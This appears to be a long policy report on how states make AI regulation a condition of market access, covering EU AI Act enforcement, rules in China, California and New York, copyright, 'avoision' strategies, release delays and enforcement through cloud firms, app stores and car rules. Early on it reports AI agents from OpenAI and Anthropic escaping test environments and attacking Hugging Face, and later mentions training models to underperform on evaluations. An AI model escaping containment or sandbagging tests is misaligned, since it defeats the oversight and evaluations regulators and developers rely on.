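The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on 29 August according to Mondaq and on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU, and 29 August was a Saturday. One set of requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks. Virkkunen said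 in an interview covered in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that several Chinese companies were among those that had to answer, so the requests were not limited to American developers or to companies that cooperate.

During tests over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had sent both companies questions on 6 November, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, ECO reported. The companies had filed incident reports, as the EU AI Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen said that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about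 reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Whether the Act applies to these incidents is disputed. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but argues that they begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading is bold, because breaking into a company's servers affects the market but is hard to call supplying a product there. People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg another argument, that the escapes could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is stronger for a model that the company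 also sells in Europe, because the company must then assess systemic risks in any case.

If neither argument succeeds, the Act will not apply to a developer that runs a dangerous model on its own computers abroad and never sells it in Europe.

The Commission may soon have to choose its argument. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said that it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, the Commission was still on the first of the five steps with the two developers whose conduct had worried it most. This pace is quick for an EU investigation, but there is no evidence yet on whether the Commission would take a popular model off the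 market.

The AI Office also has a small staff. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 of its 140 people worked on AI safety in mid-2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Swiss think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not count quite the same jobs, but the gap is wide. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the Office. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

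### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used to select staff, grade students or judge creditworthiness. The rules were due to apply from August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

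The Omnibus delay does not change the rules for general-purpose models, but a foreign company selling recruitment software in Europe faces no high-risk duties for another year. The Omnibus also postponed the rules for medical devices and for software that manages workers. Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident in their forecast for these products, so nobody can test it there yet.

### China, California and New York

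China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that use generative AI only internally. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. If a service from outside the mainland breaks Chinese law, the national internet regulator can have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. This does not require the developer to cooperate or to have a representative in China.

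Chinese rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and the list of forbidden content begins with calls to subvert state power. Much of the testing under these rules has little to do with the dangerous abilities that concern European regulators. A foreign developer could hardly meet these requirements with the version it sells elsewhere, because customers abroad would object to the censorship, so it would make a Chinese version or stay out of the Chinese market.

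California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or have begun to, and its definition of a developer does not depend on location. Whether California can enforce the law against a company in Shanghai therefore depends on the ordinary rules about when its courts have jurisdiction over foreign companies. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with revenues above 500 million dollars must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

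New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, explicitly applies to frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

| | Link between developer and territory | Threshold | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Supplies a model or system in the EU, or the system's output is used there | 10²³ calculations; 10²⁵ for systemic risk | Removal from the market; fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
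| China | Serves the public in mainland China | Ability to influence public opinion | Blocking |
| California | None in the definition | 10²⁶ calculations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Model built, deployed or operated at least partly in the state | 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

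The American penalties are small relative to the revenue of large developers. A developer with 10 billion dollars in revenue can be fined up to 1 million dollars for a single violation in California and up to 300 million in the EU. California's law also does not let officials take a model off the market. It works mainly through publicity and the developers' local presence, since several of the largest have their headquarters in the state. It is therefore a weak access condition for a foreign developer without offices there, and its revenue threshold exempts a small foreign company from the heaviest duties, however capable its model is.

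### Training in another country

Copyright is the clearest example of a rule that a developer can escape by training abroad. Training a model involves copying large numbers of texts or images, and a country's copyright law generally applies only to copying within its territory.

The EU AI Act attaches a copyright duty to the sale of a model. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and under Recital 106 this applies regardless of where the model was trained. The recital's stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining a competitive advantage in the EU by training under lower copyright standards elsewhere, an argument that resembles the case for a carbon border charge. But a recital explains the law and cannot create a duty by itself, and Yew and colleagues regard it as an open question whether EU copyright law covers machine learning outside the EU. If it does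 not, a developer could have an adequate policy for complying with EU law and still train abroad on works that the law would have protected in Europe.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in England, accusing it of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. Getty dropped this central claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom.

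Getty's remaining copyright claim against Stability AI concerned imports. Under British copyright law, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. This is a market-access condition, though Parliament wrote it for things like pirated books and records. In November 2025 the High Court decided that an "article" could be intangible, such as a downloadable model. But it held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because the model does not store or reproduce the images it was trained on. Getty won only on a narrow trademark point about watermarks in some generated images. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal the ruling on infringing copies.

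Under the trial ruling, an old import rule does not cover a model trained abroad, because the rule applies only if the finished product contains the copied work. A legislature could cover such models by making lawful training a condition of sale. It would then have to find out how foreign developers trained their models, and the summaries that the AI Act requires are a first attempt to get that information. This may be why the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies about missing summaries within weeks of gaining its powers.

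### Staying outside the rules

Yew and colleagues examine how a company might obey the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. They call this "avoision", a word from tax law for conduct between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. They distinguish three types, in which a company tries to escape the whole Act by staying outside its scope, some or all of its duties by using an exemption, or the heavier duties by qualifying for a category with lighter requirements. They include only strategies that would be financially worthwhile. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as 400,000 euros for some systems, or add 17 percent to development costs.

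Most of these strategies are hypotheses. The Act was new when Yew and colleagues wrote, and there was little documented avoision, so they relied largely on precedents from other fields. In one, Chrysler imported a car as a passenger vehicle to avoid a tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under American environmental rules.

Only some of the strategies depend on being abroad, and only those matter for leakage. A company could run its AI outside the EU and have an employee there read the output before making a decision that affects Europeans. The company would then argue that only a human decision reached the EU. In the earlier example, the contractor in Singapore would have a clerk approve each credit score and send the bank a yes or no. People tend to rely too much on advice from machines, so the clerk might change very little. Ordinary software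 could also take the employee's place. For instance, AI abroad could label a video's images, speech and sound, and a simple program could combine the labels into the one tag that European users search by.

Recital 22 gives the Commission a good answer to both, since it calls for the Act to cover foreign output intended for use in the Union. The courts will decide how far that answer holds, and Yew and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state explicitly that such arrangements are covered. An American case suggests that judges may not treat the location of the servers as decisive. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply because the processing took place on remote servers. The court declined to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from within the state.

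Any developer, in Europe or outside it, could also try to avoid or reduce its obligations by calling a project scientific research, or by releasing the model openly, which brings lighter duties if the model poses no systemic risk. It could train a large model for its own use and then train a smaller one to imitate it, so that the model it sells stays under 10²⁵ calculations. It could choose tests on which its model looks weak, or train the model to underperform on them, as Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that cut emissions during tests. The Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, but it would first need to know what the model can do.

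A company that sells a tutoring program to schools might also present it as a general-purpose model with many uses, including teaching, to avoid the heavier duties that apply to education as a high-risk field. The Omnibus has removed most of the reason to do this until the end of 2027.

For a large foreign developer, the estimated 400,000 euros is too small to justify such elaborate arrangements. Delay, disclosure of training data and the risk of having to withdraw a model are likely to matter more. The simplest lawful way to avoid all three is to keep a model, or its most capable features, out of Europe.

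## How have developers responded to access conditions so far?

Developers have sometimes kept models out of Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. About one in nine reached the European Union late or not at all.

### Late and missing models

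The researchers looked for models released in the United States that reached the EU or the UK later or not at all. They used public sources to judge the main cause of each delay or absence.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing releases, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Late or missing releases, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |
| Wait for the model ranked highest at the time | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

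Of 375 releases, 11 percent is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26. Together that is about 67, close to the study's total of 68 cases, so the study probably counts a model twice if it was late in both places. GovAI tentatively identifies regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

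A delay can affect some customers and not others. European software companies could use Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus through the API on the same day as American ones, but the European public waited 71 days for the web version.

The main obstacle was data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text models. The GDPR protects privacy rather than safety, but it works as an access condition because it binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It also affects training, the stage at which a separate version for Europe costs most, because a developer cannot easily remove Europeans' personal data from a model already trained on it. For some models, staying out of Europe may have been the cheapest lawful choice.

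Britain kept broadly the same data protection law after leaving the EU, yet developers delayed or withheld fewer models there. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Market size supports this explanation. Britain's market is much smaller, so if regulators had applied the law in the same way, developers weighing revenue against compliance costs should have skipped Britain more often than the EU.

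Meta's rate is more than twice the average, so the other three companies together must be below 11 percent. Meta suspended the European launch of its Llama 3 models that process images as well as text, and ActuIA interprets this as a choice to avoid EU rules on data protection, digital markets and AI.

Delays have become less common. GovAI suggests that companies have grown more commercial and hired more compliance staff, and that regulators have clarified what the law requires. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model came late to the EU or the UK. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, went only to selected organisations. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and its public model, Fable. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

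GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release. The Act's duties for general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The result therefore shows how four companies behaved when ignoring the Act carried little immediate risk. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists the AI Act among the reasons technology companies most often give for launching late in the EU, but a company can blame a law for a delay that has other causes.

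The same problem affects the 56 cases that GovAI attributes to regulation. The researchers could not see the companies' internal decisions, and a company that wants lighter rules has a reason to blame the existing ones in public. GovAI did not have the study formally peer reviewed. The study also covers only large American developers, so it leaves out Chinese companies and the small foreign developers that fixed compliance costs are most likely to drive away.

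Release dates also don't show whether or how developers complied. A model released in Paris and New York on the same day may have met EU rules in both cities, had extra restrictions in Paris, or broken EU rules without any regulator acting.

### When a regulator cuts off access

Regulators have also blocked services that were already available. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and restored it about four weeks later. By then it had published an explanation of how it used personal data in training, given Europeans a form to object to that use, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age.

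The Garante later fined OpenAI 15 million euros. According to ActuIA, a Rome court overturned the fine in early 2026 on procedural grounds, because Ireland's regulator had taken over responsibility for OpenAI in February 2024. The court did not settle whether OpenAI had broken the law. Losing Italian users for four weeks had led OpenAI to change its service long before the proceedings ended, after nearly three years, without a lasting fine.

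In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked how DeepSeek's chatbot handled personal data. The Chinese companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante then ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

In South Korea, DeepSeek conceded that it had paid too little attention to the country's privacy law. In February it agreed with the regulator to suspend new downloads of its app, though existing users could keep using it. Downloads resumed at the end of April, after DeepSeek published a privacy policy in Korean and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training.

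Developers restored access in Italy and South Korea by making minor changes to notices, forms and the handling of data. Neither regulator made the developer train a new model or test for dangerous abilities. The cases show that even a medium-sized market can obtain such changes within weeks or months if the developer accepts the regulator's authority. They give little indication of how a developer would respond to a more burdensome safety condition that delayed a release or made the model less useful.

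### Companies that cite the AI Act

Compliance is often harder to see than the withdrawal of a model, but one way to look for it is to read what companies write about themselves. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company, did this for a large sample of the world's bigger companies. *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) explains that a language model read each company's public reports and policies and filled in a questionnaire only where the text gave explicit evidence. Analysts spot-checked at least 10 percent of the sample, and the Foundation invited companies to correct their entries.

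Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that, among 2,973 companies, 47 percent of those that cite the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU. American companies are the largest national group, with 35 percent of the non-EU total.

These percentages are based on a small number of companies. Only 13 percent of the sample say they follow any formal framework for governing AI, and 53 percent of those cite the AI Act. That is about 205 companies, of which about 96 (47 percent) are outside the EU. The Foundation's regional breakdown lists 676 companies in Europe outside the UK, so at least 2,296 companies in the sample are outside the EU. About 4 percent of them cite the Act, compared with at least 16 percent of EU companies. The 47 percent share is so high partly because the sample has more than three times as many companies outside the EU as inside it.

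Interest is greater among companies likely to sell in Europe. One in five American information technology companies in the sample cites the Act. The Foundation says the effect is "not yet broad-based, but it is visible, significant" and concentrated among companies with the strongest market reasons to align with EU rules.

Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. The data do not show this, because the Act also binds many companies outside the EU. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* separates four things that people call a Brussels Effect, and the first is that some EU laws apply outside the EU by their own terms. An American software company that cites the Act may be describing a duty it already has towards its European customers.

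A citation also does not show that a company has changed a product. A bank in Toronto could write in its annual report that its AI policy follows the Act while leaving its credit-scoring software as it was. A software company could change only the version it sells in Europe, or cite the Act for checks it introduced years earlier.

Other answers in the dataset suggest that companies' written policies often go further than their practice. The Foundation found that 40 percent of companies report that their board or a committee oversees AI, but only 2.7 percent report a formal registry of their AI models. Without a registry, a company would struggle to work out which of its products meet the Act. According to Hajdari, 12.4 percent require a person to review individual AI decisions. These figures may understate what companies do, because a company can keep a registry without saying so publicly.

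### Signing the code of practice

The developers of the most advanced models have made a more specific commitment by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. About 26 companies were among the first to sign in August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada and Mistral AI from France.

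Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Companies that decline the code do not get the legal certainty that signatories have, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

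Signing the EU code of practice has practical advantages for a developer that intends to stay in Europe. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but most of the large American developers signed anyway. This suggests that a home government's opposition does not always keep companies from accepting EU rules.

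The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signing as a signal that a provider intends to follow the code, but a signature does not prove compliance. The duty to publish a summary of training data, which took effect for new models in August 2025, is an early test. Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that some companies had published only a paragraph or two, and questions whether some large developers would keep the commitments they made in the code.

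Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that the companies were deliberately delaying. The Commission could not enforce the duty for a year, and each company may have been waiting for another to publish the first full summary. Publishing early would have revealed information to competitors without avoiding any penalty. This fits the earlier illustration, in which a developer gains by ignoring a condition that nobody enforces. The AI Office's letters to more than 30 companies in August 2026 were the first sign that waiting might lead to penalties.

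Signing the code does not oblige a company to apply its measures to models it sells only outside the EU, and there is little direct evidence on whether signatories do so. Better security and evaluations benefit customers everywhere, so the open question is whether signatories also apply filters and limits on use outside the EU.

Release dates are indirect evidence of how developers have responded. If signatories did lengthy safety work only for Europe, their models should arrive there later than in the United States. GovAI found no such lag for public releases in early 2026. Developers may have finished the work before releasing their models worldwide, or the code may have required little beyond what they already did. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks for managing severe risks in 2023, before the code existed. Under either explanation, customers outside Europe get a model that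 has been through the same tests, but the EU has changed what they get only under the first.

### Compliance in Europe or everywhere

Privacy law offers better evidence on where companies apply EU rules, because the GDPR has been in force since 2018 and outsiders can observe some of its effects. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compares how 525 popular websites treat visitors from different countries. On average, the sites made 50.5 percent fewer connections to trackers, which follow people across the web, for visits from Germany and Spain than for visits from countries outside the EU.

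Cookie banners followed a similar pattern. The sites tended to show them either in every country, mainly in EU countries, or nowhere. The 28 percent that showed banners everywhere are evidence of a moderate Brussels Effect. For many of the other sites, the researchers describe a "Brussels shield", which protects people in the EU and does little for anyone else. Websites can easily switch trackers on or off by country, and AI safety measures that are as easy to switch are likely to stay local too.

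The wording of privacy policies has spread more widely. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers of language models still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies. It found few signs of the AI Act, which only Mistral mentioned explicitly, in a supplementary document. Privacy policies are an unlikely place to describe safety tests, so this is weak evidence about the Act's effect on testing. The contrast with the Thomson Reuters Foundation's figures also shows how much the findings depend on which documents researchers read.

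In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched for mentions of the Act in the description pages of all public models, datasets and demonstration apps on Hugging Face that existed by 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Of more than 4.2 million pages, 1,394 (0.033 percent) mentioned the Act. Two people read and classified each candidate, which mattered because the search also picked up unrelated uses of "AIA", including the code for the Arosi language.

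Of the 1,394 mentions, 1,129 were statements about compliance or who is responsible for it, often only a sentence or two long. Some stated that users in the EU had to follow the Act themselves. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the statements contain more about who is responsible than about how anyone complies.

The remaining 99.97 percent of pages do not necessarily break the law. Many describe datasets, small experiments or adapted models that may fall outside the main duties, and a developer can comply without naming the Act. The study also found some confusion about the Act's scope. One owner declared a model exempt because its training had used less than 10²³ calculations, a figure from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act.

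Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a discussion in which the owners of the image generator Stable Diffusion announced that they had retired versions 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the AI Act's requirements in 2026. The models had been on an international platform, so the decision affected users everywhere. The example is small because the versions were old and the owners also wanted to tidy up their range of models.

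### Are EU rules spreading?

Those who see a Brussels Effect for AI point mainly to the Foundation's data. An outside contributor to The Brussels Times argues for the effect in *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), citing the Act's heaviest fines, which reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The contributor expects companies to adopt the strictest rules everywhere because separate systems of AI governance may be too complicated and risky.

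The 7 percent fine applies only to prohibited practices, and the maximum for general-purpose models is less than half as high. The contributor also says that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital rules by changing only their European services, which the argument predicts companies will avoid. The article concedes that influence differs from impact, and that the Act must protect people as well as appear in company policies.

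The sceptics mostly look at governments. Bologa argues in *Burying the Brussels Effect* that few countries are copying the Act. Switzerland has chosen instead to adjust its existing laws to the Council of Europe's AI convention, though its officials want to stay compatible with the EU to protect Swiss companies. Norway is adopting the Act, but it takes on most EU market law as a member of the European Economic Area, so its decision is weak evidence of the Act's appeal elsewhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the US federal government has actively opposed even states' attempts to regulate the most advanced AI.

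Legal scholars have reached similar conclusions. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* argues that there are good reasons to doubt that the Act will become a global standard as the GDPR did. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the Act's influence abroad is better described as "experimentalism", in which governments try out rules and learn from one another's experience. Both appeared before much of the Act took effect, so they could say little about how companies would respond to enforcement.

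The two sides are partly answering different questions, since companies can follow the Act even where legislatures decline to copy it. The lack of similar laws elsewhere still matters to companies, because a developer that applies a safety measure worldwide pays for it everywhere, even if Europe is the only large market that requires it.

The evidence up to late 2026 supports a narrow version of the optimistic view. Large developers have generally stayed in the European market, most of the leading American ones have signed the code, and some companies elsewhere use the Act as a reference. There is much less evidence that the Act has made models safer for people outside Europe. Such an effect would be hard to detect, because a developer that tests a model once for the EU and then sells it worldwide may never mention the Act to its other customers.

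## Can a condition be enforced on AI sold over the internet or built into goods?

The large American developers that signed the EU's code have offices and bank accounts in Europe that a regulator can act against. Other developers have neither, and some models reach the market only as part of a car or a consultant's report. A state has to work through other companies to enforce a condition on these developers and models.

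### From the customer to the server

Suppose an insurance broker in Lisbon buys API access to an untested model on servers in Singapore. The broker's software sends a claim over the internet, along with a key that identifies the broker's account. The server checks the key, runs the model and returns a summary. The developer charges the broker's card monthly. A customs officer would have nothing to inspect, but several companies are, or could be, involved in such a sale, and each would have some information about it.

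| Party | What it can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Each customer's account, payment details and apparent location | The real location of someone who hides it, or who is using a reseller's account |
| Payment firm | The seller, the amount and the country of the card | Which model the money paid for, or whether it passed any tests |
| Reseller | Its own customers and the service it buys | How the developer tested the model |
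| Cloud host | Its customer's identity, bills and use of computing power | What data trained the model, or whether the developer ran a particular test |
| App store | The app's maker, its description and where people download it | Which model answers from the maker's servers |
| Business customer | What it bought and how it uses it | Whether the seller is running the model named in the contract |

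The provider knows the most about its model, but it may be out of the regulator's reach. Payment firms, cloud hosts and app stores are more likely to have local assets, but they cannot judge whether a model is safe. A regulator could publish a register of approved models and tell these companies not to deal with the rest, much as American law already requires payment companies to block payments for illegal online gambling. The regulator would still have to find out which sellers use unapproved models.

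Small resellers are the hardest to find. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often to people in countries where the developer does not sell. Of 92 research projects from two 2024 conferences that used language-model APIs, 21 relied on at least one such service. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services identified, and four of the services had closed by the time the paper was finished. These sellers were evading the developers' own limits on location, but the same kind of business could bring untested models into a regulated market, and a regulator that fined one might have nobody to collect from.

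### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

A provider that has to treat some users differently must be able to tell them apart, and an American order in June 2026 showed how hard this can be.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, a flaw it considered minor.

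Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including those who used Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The order had taken effect immediately, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The order was an export control, and its legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department imposed it by a letter telling one company that it now needed a licence. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code, and the department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these controls. An access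 condition can avoid the question of whether access is an export if the law applies to supplying a service, as the EU AI Act does, because the model does not have to cross a border.

Sorting users by location is also easier than sorting them by nationality. A developer can reasonably guess from an internet address or a payment card that a customer is in France, but cannot tell from either whether a customer in Ohio is a French citizen. Developers already sort by location when they release a model in the United States and hold it back from Europe.

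Location checks still miss people who want to avoid them. RTÉ reported that some users in China reach American chatbots through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make their traffic appear to come from another country. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic wrote that companies from countries it does not serve, including China, were gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It responded by also barring any organisation more than half owned by companies based in those countries. A bank could similarly avoid its home state's access condition by buying an untested model through a foreign branch and letting staff at home use it.

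As a partial solution, the American government on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A provider can check a few hundred organisations far more easily than millions of individuals, because organisations have registration numbers and contracts and know who their staff are.

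How strictly a state treats mistakes also affects what a provider does. Anthropic had no notice, and serving even one foreign national would have broken the order. An access condition could give providers months to prepare and accept reasonable checks, which would make them less likely to withdraw a model from everyone. But if providers can tell customers apart cheaply and reliably, they can also keep a separate version for the regulated market cheaply and reliably. A developer that could not tell Europeans from other customers would have to sell the compliant version everywhere or leave every market, and few would choose to leave.

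### Customer checks by cloud companies

Many developers rent the computers that train and run their models, so cloud companies could help enforce a condition. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify large customers' identities, as banks must. At the time, American cloud companies had no such duty. Under the proposal, they would keep records on customers whose computing use passed a threshold and report those that matched the government's description of a high-risk customer.

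Cloud companies already track how many hours each customer rents their chips, because they bill by the hour, and they can convert those hours into calculations. A customer that rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, with each chip doing 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, uses about 2.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. If the customer instead splits the training equally among three cloud companies, copying the partly trained model from one to the next, each company records only about 0.9 × 10²⁵. Egan and Heim therefore want cloud companies to cooperate with one another as well as with the government.

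President Biden's executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

These checks were meant to identify who is training powerful models, whereas enforcing an access condition requires identifying who is selling them. Egan and Heim's proposal does not cover running models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) also concentrates on companies that rent out computing power and excludes services that offer ready-made models. But it does suggest that a cloud company could ask whether a model has the required licence or certificate and refuse to run it if not, which would suit an access condition.

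The cloud company would have to trust the certificate. Heim and colleagues explain that the company can usually tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot see whether the customer ran a particular safety test. They hope that "confidential computing", which processes data in a protected part of a chip, will eventually let customers prove such things without revealing their code or data.

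A condition enforced this way works best when a foreign developer sells through a cloud company that does business in the regulating state, as Z.AI does through Amazon. It does nothing about a developer that owns its data centres or rents from a cloud company that does no business there. For this reason, Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential.

### App stores and search engines

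Enforcing a condition through app stores is useful when an app's maker is small, anonymous or far away. The EU is trying this with "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes and fall under the ban that the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act.

On 2 December 2026, the first day of the EU ban on AI nudification apps, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they kept the apps from spreading and what they did to stop users, including minors, from downloading them (The Brussels Times, 2026). According to StartupCafe's *Intră în aplicare interzicerea aplicațiilor AI de „nudificare” în Uniunea Europeană* (2026), the Commission chose these companies because people often find the apps through app stores and can also find them through search engines.

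The Commission used two laws. The AI Act bans the apps and sets its heaviest fines for breaches of that ban. The Commission questioned the platforms under the Digital Services Act, which requires large online services to assess and reduce the risks they help to spread. Without the Digital Services Act, the Commission would have had far less power over a shop that sells a banned app but did not make it. The questions could lead to investigations and fines, but they are not findings that any platform broke the law, as Noticias RCN's *Sistemas IA que generan o manipulan imágenes sexuales quedan prohibidos* notes. It is too early to know whether the apps will become harder to find.

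App stores can identify nudification apps fairly easily because the apps have to advertise what they do to attract users. A writing assistant that sends its requests to an untested model is harder to identify because it looks like any other writing assistant. The store could require its maker to name the model and show a certificate, and remove apps whose makers refuse. But a maker could name one model and use another, and people could still use the same service through a website.

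### Software in imported cars

Goods are easier to stop than internet traffic, and the United States already has a border measure on software in cars. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on connected vehicles, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). The rule is meant to stop China and Russia from collecting data from cars or controlling them remotely.

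The rule covers the software that connects a car to the outside world and the software that drives it without a human, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues New General Authorization 3, Creating A “Trusted Supplier” Program* (2026). From model year 2027, companies cannot import or sell cars with such software from suppliers that have a sufficient link to China or Russia. BIS explains that a ban on importing connection hardware starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. Carmakers with such a link cannot sell new connected cars from model year 2027, even if they build them in the United States.

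Importers and carmakers do much of the checking. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), they must file a declaration at least 60 days before they first import or sell each model year, certifying that they have investigated their supply chain and comply with the rule. Officials therefore do not have to inspect the software of every car that arrives at a port.

Under the rule, Polestar, a Swedish company controlled by the Chinese carmaker Geely, must stop selling new cars in the United States from model year 2027 because BIS did not give it permission to continue, ClubAlfa's *Polestar faces US sales ban because of Chinese software* reports. Geely also owns Volvo, which can keep selling under certain conditions. Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026) takes this to mean that officials look at how each brand develops and manages its connectivity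 software and hardware rather than specifically at who owns it, but ClubAlfa lists ownership among the factors they consider.

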